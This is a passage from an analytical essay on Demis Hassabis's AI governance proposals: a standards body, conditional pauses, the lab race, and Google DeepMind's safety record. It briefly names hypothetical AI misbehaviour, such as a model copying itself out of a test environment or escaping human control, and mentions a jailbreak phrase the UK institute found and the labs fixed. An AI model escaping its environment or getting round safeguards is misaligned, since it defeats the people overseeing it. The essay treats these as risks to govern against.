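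A harder problem is that the tests come just before release, when the lab has already trained the model and may have been using it internally for months. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Hassabis named one such risk in his essay, the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves. A lab could run such a system for a long time without selling it. His recommendations on internal security and safety research would help but are not binding, and the proposal contains no test that a lab must pass before starting or continuing training.

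A coordinated slowdown could extend to training, but Hassabis did not say what would trigger one. He wrote that the Body could coordinate it "if deemed necessary", without saying who would decide or on what evidence. Semafor read the clause as allowing a mandated pause, but Hassabis wrote only of coordinating a slowdown. Leaving the trigger open may be reasonable because he expects some dangers to become clear only over time, and a rule written in 2026 might miss them. But the labs would then have to settle the question during an emergency, each with a great deal of money at stake. The Body could reduce this problem by naming a few triggers in advance, such as a model copying itself out of a test environment, and keeping its discretion for everything else.

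In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argued that design choices like these would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked. Within about two months, the companies faced the bigger choice of whether to go ahead without the government.

### Whether the body exists

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the Standards Body running "before year-end" and that the signals from the administration were "very positive". On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of his proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

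By then federal support was in doubt. The companies had wanted government oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough backing inside the administration. They now plan to set up the body themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, it does not appear to exist.

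Losing government backing changes the plan more than a delay would. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law and the SEC back it. A private AI body could test Heron and publish the results, but it could not keep Heron off the US market, so the scheme would remain voluntary, which Hassabis intended only as a first phase. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can also face antitrust challenges, a risk that federal supervision of the body would reduce. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Hassabis seems to agree, since he wanted the tests to become compulsory.

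### Pausing and slowing down

Hassabis discussed a pause near AGI well before he had a plan for one. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he said he had always imagined that as researchers got close to AGI, it might be best to stop improving their systems' performance for a while. They could then analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what their limits were. He wanted the world's best mathematicians to help.

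In September 2025 two activists, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get a firmer promise from Hassabis. They wanted him to commit publicly to a conditional pause, in which the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. Hassabis made no such promise during the strike.

Four months later, in the Bloomberg interview at Davos, Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major developer in the world would accept one, "to give regulation time to catch up" and society time to adjust. "I think so," he replied, and he went on to describe his dream of scientific collaboration. He accepted the principle, but Chang had asked what he would advocate, whereas the hunger strikers had asked what his company would do. Her condition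 would also be very hard to meet, because a single large developer that refused would release everyone else.

Hassabis was more tentative on stage with Amodei that week. He said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get this right, but "that would require some coordination". His forecast was already slower than Amodei's. He gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade, while Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything within one or two years. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline but could not simply slow down, because rivals abroad were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted sales of advanced chips to China to stop, which would leave American companies to settle the pace among themselves.

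In September 2026 Amodei called for slower releases in an essay, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". Legg was similarly guarded about slower releases. Hassabis does seem to have relaxed his terms. In January he had agreed to the idea of a pause by every big developer in the world, but the plan he endorsed in September could begin in democracies.

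Those details include how long such a slowdown could last. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Hassabis has estimated that the best Chinese companies are only about six months behind. If both men are right, American companies acting alone could slow down by about six months, which is useful for testing a model or repairing a safeguard but short for the mathematical analysis Hassabis described in 2022. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. American companies were also divided, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

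None of Hassabis's statements commits Google to slowing down alone. By September he was also less able to make such a commitment. He had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August, three weeks after publishing his proposal, in a reorganisation that followed model delays and several senior departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the changes would accelerate work on AGI, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*.

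### How large he thinks the risk is

Hassabis has been less willing than Legg to give numbers. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he declined to give a probability of doom because it would imply a precision that nobody has, though he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He told Axios in December 2025 that his estimate was "non-zero", which could describe a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. That is enough to support his argument that the risk deserves serious attention, but it isn't enough to determine how long a slowdown would be worthwhile.

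He is more definite about what the risk depends on. At Davos he called the technical side "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", and he thought fragmented projects racing one another would make it much harder. His optimism about alignment therefore depends on having that time and space, a condition he said in his July essay that the field was not meeting.

His warnings have become more specific. In 2023 he located the danger a few generations ahead. On 14 October 2026 he told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents were "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said current systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. The short timeframe makes this one of his easier predictions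 to check.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human direction, and called for international agreement that humans must stay in control. Hassabis backed him the next day in a post on X, calling human oversight and regularly updated safety standards essential for limiting the risks and realising AI's potential. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that includes independent checks on AI. Such an agreement could bring governments back into a plan that the companies are now pursuing without them in the US.

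## The 2023 extinction statement and the competition with OpenAI

Hassabis had already signed a short public warning about AI before his post in support of Burnham. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by him and many other researchers and executives: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

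Hassabis and Legg both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did DeepMind's other founder, Suleyman, who had left to run another AI company. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signatories, which also includes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei but no leader of Meta. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or in person, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

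Signatories endorsed a view about priorities and very little else. The statement doesn't call for a pause or for limits on what anyone may build, and it gives no probability of extinction. TechYes reports that the organisers kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign. The headline of the organisers' own press release went further, putting the risk "on scale with nuclear war", whereas the statement compared only how much attention the two dangers deserve, not how large they are.

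An open letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and outsiders could have checked whether labs complied. The extinction statement did not commit anyone to stop training bigger models. It still had some value because, after May 2023, no leading lab could easily dismiss extinction risk as a fringe concern when its own chief executive had probably signed the statement.

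About a month before he signed the extinction statement, Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that "this is wartime" because OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". millicosm quotes the remark from Mallaby's book, *The Infinity Machine*.

### From one project to a race

Hassabis had not planned on having rivals. According to Mallaby, he hoped to bring the best AI researchers together in one team, and sometimes imagined them working at a secluded research centre like the Manhattan Project's. A single team could take its time, as could several teams under one parent, which Legg had proposed in 2009.

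The sale to Google in 2014 was meant to protect this plan. Hassabis was tired of raising money and needed computing power, which Google could supply. Mallaby told Jack Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that Hassabis also got Google to agree not to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes and to have an ethics committee separate from the company's leadership oversee it.

The oversight board met once, in 2015, with Elon Musk as chair. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind the year before but lost to Google. Later in 2015 he and Altman founded OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google, and Hassabis concluded that Musk had used what he heard at the meeting to double-cross him. Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that the early discussions among OpenAI's founders were all about safety and about being more responsible than DeepMind.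 In 2021 a group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough left to start Anthropic, which promised to be more careful still but, like OpenAI, intensified the competition.

From 2016 to 2019, Hassabis secretly pressed Google for an independent board with the final say over how the company released AI. The effort, known inside the company as Project Mario, failed because Google would not give outsiders power over its own technology.

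DeepMind also misjudged the science. It had made its name with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and Hassabis gave little weight to language models, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026). OpenAI bet on language models. By about 2019, DeepMind was underestimating how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and it fell behind.

Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?* notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just after Hassabis and Mallaby first met to discuss the book. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Before ChatGPT, the leading labs had generally been slow to release new models. OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Google responded with a chatbot called Bard, but the launch went badly and the company's market value fell by more than $100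 billion.

Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. Hassabis ran the combined lab with "strike teams", in which researchers work on shared code towards a fixed result, a method he had brought from the games industry, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023 and major new versions in February and December 2024 and in March and November 2025. By then Gemini was ahead of OpenAI's models on benchmarks, and Hassabis had made OpenAI declare a "code red", according to the headline of Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*. Google's managers had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. Gemini later lost its lead, and Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June 2026 launch date by months, though Gemini 4 was out by late October.

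In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. In February of that year he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). In July 2026 he wrote that the labs were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that their advances were outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology.

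Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in June 2026 that the "broad arcs" of the original plan had gone "unbelievably well", according to McDowell (2026). He was less cheerful with Mallaby and called his situation paradoxical. He said that he and Legg had foreseen around 2010 that AI would be very powerful by about 2030, and had done a great deal to make that happen. He had also hoped to control the technology and make it safe, but that had not worked.

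### Why neither lab slows alone

The table shows how two labs can both want a slower pace and still race. The numbers are invented and represent how much each lab values each outcome.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 3 points by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better for Lab A by one point whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So they both race and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed down.

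This is the usual defence of people who warn about AI and build it anyway, and it depends on the numbers. The most doubtful is the 4, which means that a lab most prefers to race while its rival holds back. That makes sense if the prize is market share, but somebody who thinks a race could kill everyone should value that outcome less. If each 4 were a 2, Lab A's best reply to a rival that slows down would be to slow down too.

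What Lab A should do then depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that Lab B slows, Lab A can expect:

- from slowing, 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from racing, 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Slowing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. The labs would then need only a good reason to believe each other. A conditional pause can provide one, and a lab that offers it gives up nothing if the others refuse. The launch of ChatGPT fits this version rather well, since OpenAI rushed because it wrongly believed a rival was about to race, not because it had seen one do so.

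The payoff of 0 for slowing alone can also be wrong. A lab with a six-month lead can use some of that time for safety work without falling behind. If slowing alone is worth 2 to that lab, it is better than racing, which is worth 1. In early 2023 Google was trying to catch up and had no such lead. It more plausibly had one in late 2025, so the case for slowing was stronger then.

The table also leaves out laws and enforceable contracts, either of which could hold both labs to a promise. It also gives each lab only two choices, though many precautions would barely slow a lab down. Competition is a poor excuse for skipping those precautions, so whether a lab takes them is a useful test of its behavior.

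### What Google DeepMind did

In July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, Google and other developers promised the White House they would publish a report on every major new model that advanced the state of the art. In March 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without publishing a report. Fortune (2025) reported the omission two weeks later. Google DeepMind published a short report about three weeks after the launch and a longer one after that.

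On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by the campaign group PauseAI, now lists 63 signatories. One of them, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" to deploy powerful AI if companies treat such promises as optional. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers rigorously checked its models, including the one at issue.

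The company has a partial defence, since the White House pledge did not require a report on the day of release, and a lab may run greater risks by using a powerful model internally than by selling it. But people need a safety report most when they are deciding whether to use a model. Writing one in time would have delayed Google DeepMind by a few weeks at most and given its rivals nothing of value. The report was three weeks late, which did no known harm but still reflects badly on the company's priorities.

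In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave Google DeepMind a C and both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. Losing that control is the danger closest to the one in the statement Hassabis and Legg signed. The institute's campaigning may influence its grades, but it gave low marks to the whole industry, not just Google DeepMind.

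Google's military work departs further from what Hassabis wanted. According to Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), the company has agreed to let the American armed forces use its AI for any lawful government purpose, despite the condition he obtained in 2014. In the same article, Hassabis accepts that fierce commercial competition has departed from his plan for developers to weigh each step more carefully.

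Mallaby adds that Google DeepMind releases open-weight models, which it cannot recall once people have downloaded them, and that these are dangerous by Hassabis's own analysis. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that Google was a "huge proponent" of open source, and in the same interview asked how anyone could stop bad actors from misusing it. Google's open models are less capable than its best Gemini models, which weakens Mallaby's criticism for now, but the criticism will become stronger if the company keeps releasing better ones.

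Hassabis and Legg do hold other companies to a standard. Their DeepMind Institute published an essay criticising the loss of transparency in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both men rely on readable reasoning for safety. But criticising a competitor is easy, and the essay will carry more weight if Google keeps Gemini's reasoning readable even when that makes the model slower or less capable.

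### The August 2026 reshuffle

Koray Kavukcuoglu began running Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. He had been its chief technology officer and had worked with Hassabis for 13 years. He is a senior vice president who reports to Sundar Pichai, and the lab no longer has its own chief executive. Hassabis is now the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

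Hassabis said AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", according to ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026). Three weeks earlier, he had written that the whole field needed "the time and space" to get the next step right. Pichai said Hassabis would be able to concentrate on the future of AGI and scientific discovery.

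The press gave more weight to Google's troubles. Nolan pointed to the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro and to several departures: Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day of the announcement to start a company, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5 per cent. A writer in Huxiu who works at a Chinese AI lab took the change to mean that Google would absorb DeepMind completely.

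Both explanations could be true. Hassabis may have wanted to spend his time on AGI as a whole, and Google may have wanted somebody else to release its models on time. He gave up direct control of Gemini just as he was saying that the next few years would be decisive. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would give his team more freedom to make choices that were not purely in its financial interest. Hassabis had spent three years trying to win that kind of freedom inside Google.

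### Sincerity, influence and self-interest

The best evidence that Hassabis means his warnings is what he did in private. He kept Project Mario so secret that when Mallaby learned of it from leaks, DeepMind's general counsel tried to stop him from publishing it. In 2023 Hassabis suggested that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hold international talks on AI safety and invite China. Mallaby heard this from Sunak's advisers, not from Hassabis, who would have mentioned it if he only wanted to look responsible. Legg was giving his warnings before DeepMind existed, so he can hardly have devised them to sell its products.

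Hassabis and Legg's sincerity does not prove that they were trapped in a race. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. millicosm doubts it, because hostile states have reached agreements on nuclear weapons and because Musk and Altman seem to have started the race for reasons unrelated to China. Hassabis also chose to sell DeepMind to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could raise enormous sums, though he could not have counted on that in 2014. Hinton has given another reason why worried scientists carry on, which is that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This probably applies to Hassabis too, given his lifelong curiosity about physics.

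Hassabis defended himself to Mallaby by saying that working as part of Google's team gave him a seat at the table, where he could argue for safety when it mattered. Mallaby calls this "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world", and the record inside Google mostly supports Mallaby, since the outside board never got its powers and the military ban lapsed. Hassabis seems to have had more success with the British government. The Wire's review of the book goes further than Mallaby and counts the Bletchley Park summit among a series of failed attempts to govern AI, but that is too harsh. Britain set up its AI institute around the time of the summit, and the institute has since found a phrase that unlocked forbidden behaviour in every leading language model and got the labs to fix it.

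Some critics think the warnings are good for business. Goldsmith suggested that having asked for regulation helps a lab if something later goes wrong. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. A warning can also make a product seem more impressive, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. A sincere warning can have all of these effects, and they give Google a reason to tolerate it. These business motives explain the public statements better than the private campaigns. Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, has said that the labs did not resist the idea of regulation and urged him to act. Few of the rules then under discussion would have burdened them much.

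The most serious charge is that anyone who believes in this danger has to stop building AGI. Mallaby himself uses the word "hypocrisy" for the gap between Hassabis's beliefs and his work, then asks what good it would do if Hassabis became a professor. The race would continue without him. This was nearly tested in August 2026, when Hassabis stopped running the lab. His successor took over at once, and Pichai promised faster progress.

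In a broader defence, Mallaby told Mounk that people have always accepted the risks of new technology and would otherwise still live in caves. This is less persuasive, because someone who takes up a risky invention mostly gambles with their own life, whereas a few labs would be gambling with everyone's, and most people have had no say.

The argument that somebody else would build AGI anyway is also stronger for a person than for a company. Google could quickly replace Hassabis, but no other company could soon match Google's chips, money and 950 million monthly Gemini users. If Google stopped, the remaining labs would have one less competitor. Neither Hassabis nor Legg could have ordered Google to stop, since it had refused them even an outside board. They could have publicly asked it to stop on the condition that the other labs did the same, as the hunger strikers outside their London office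 wanted.
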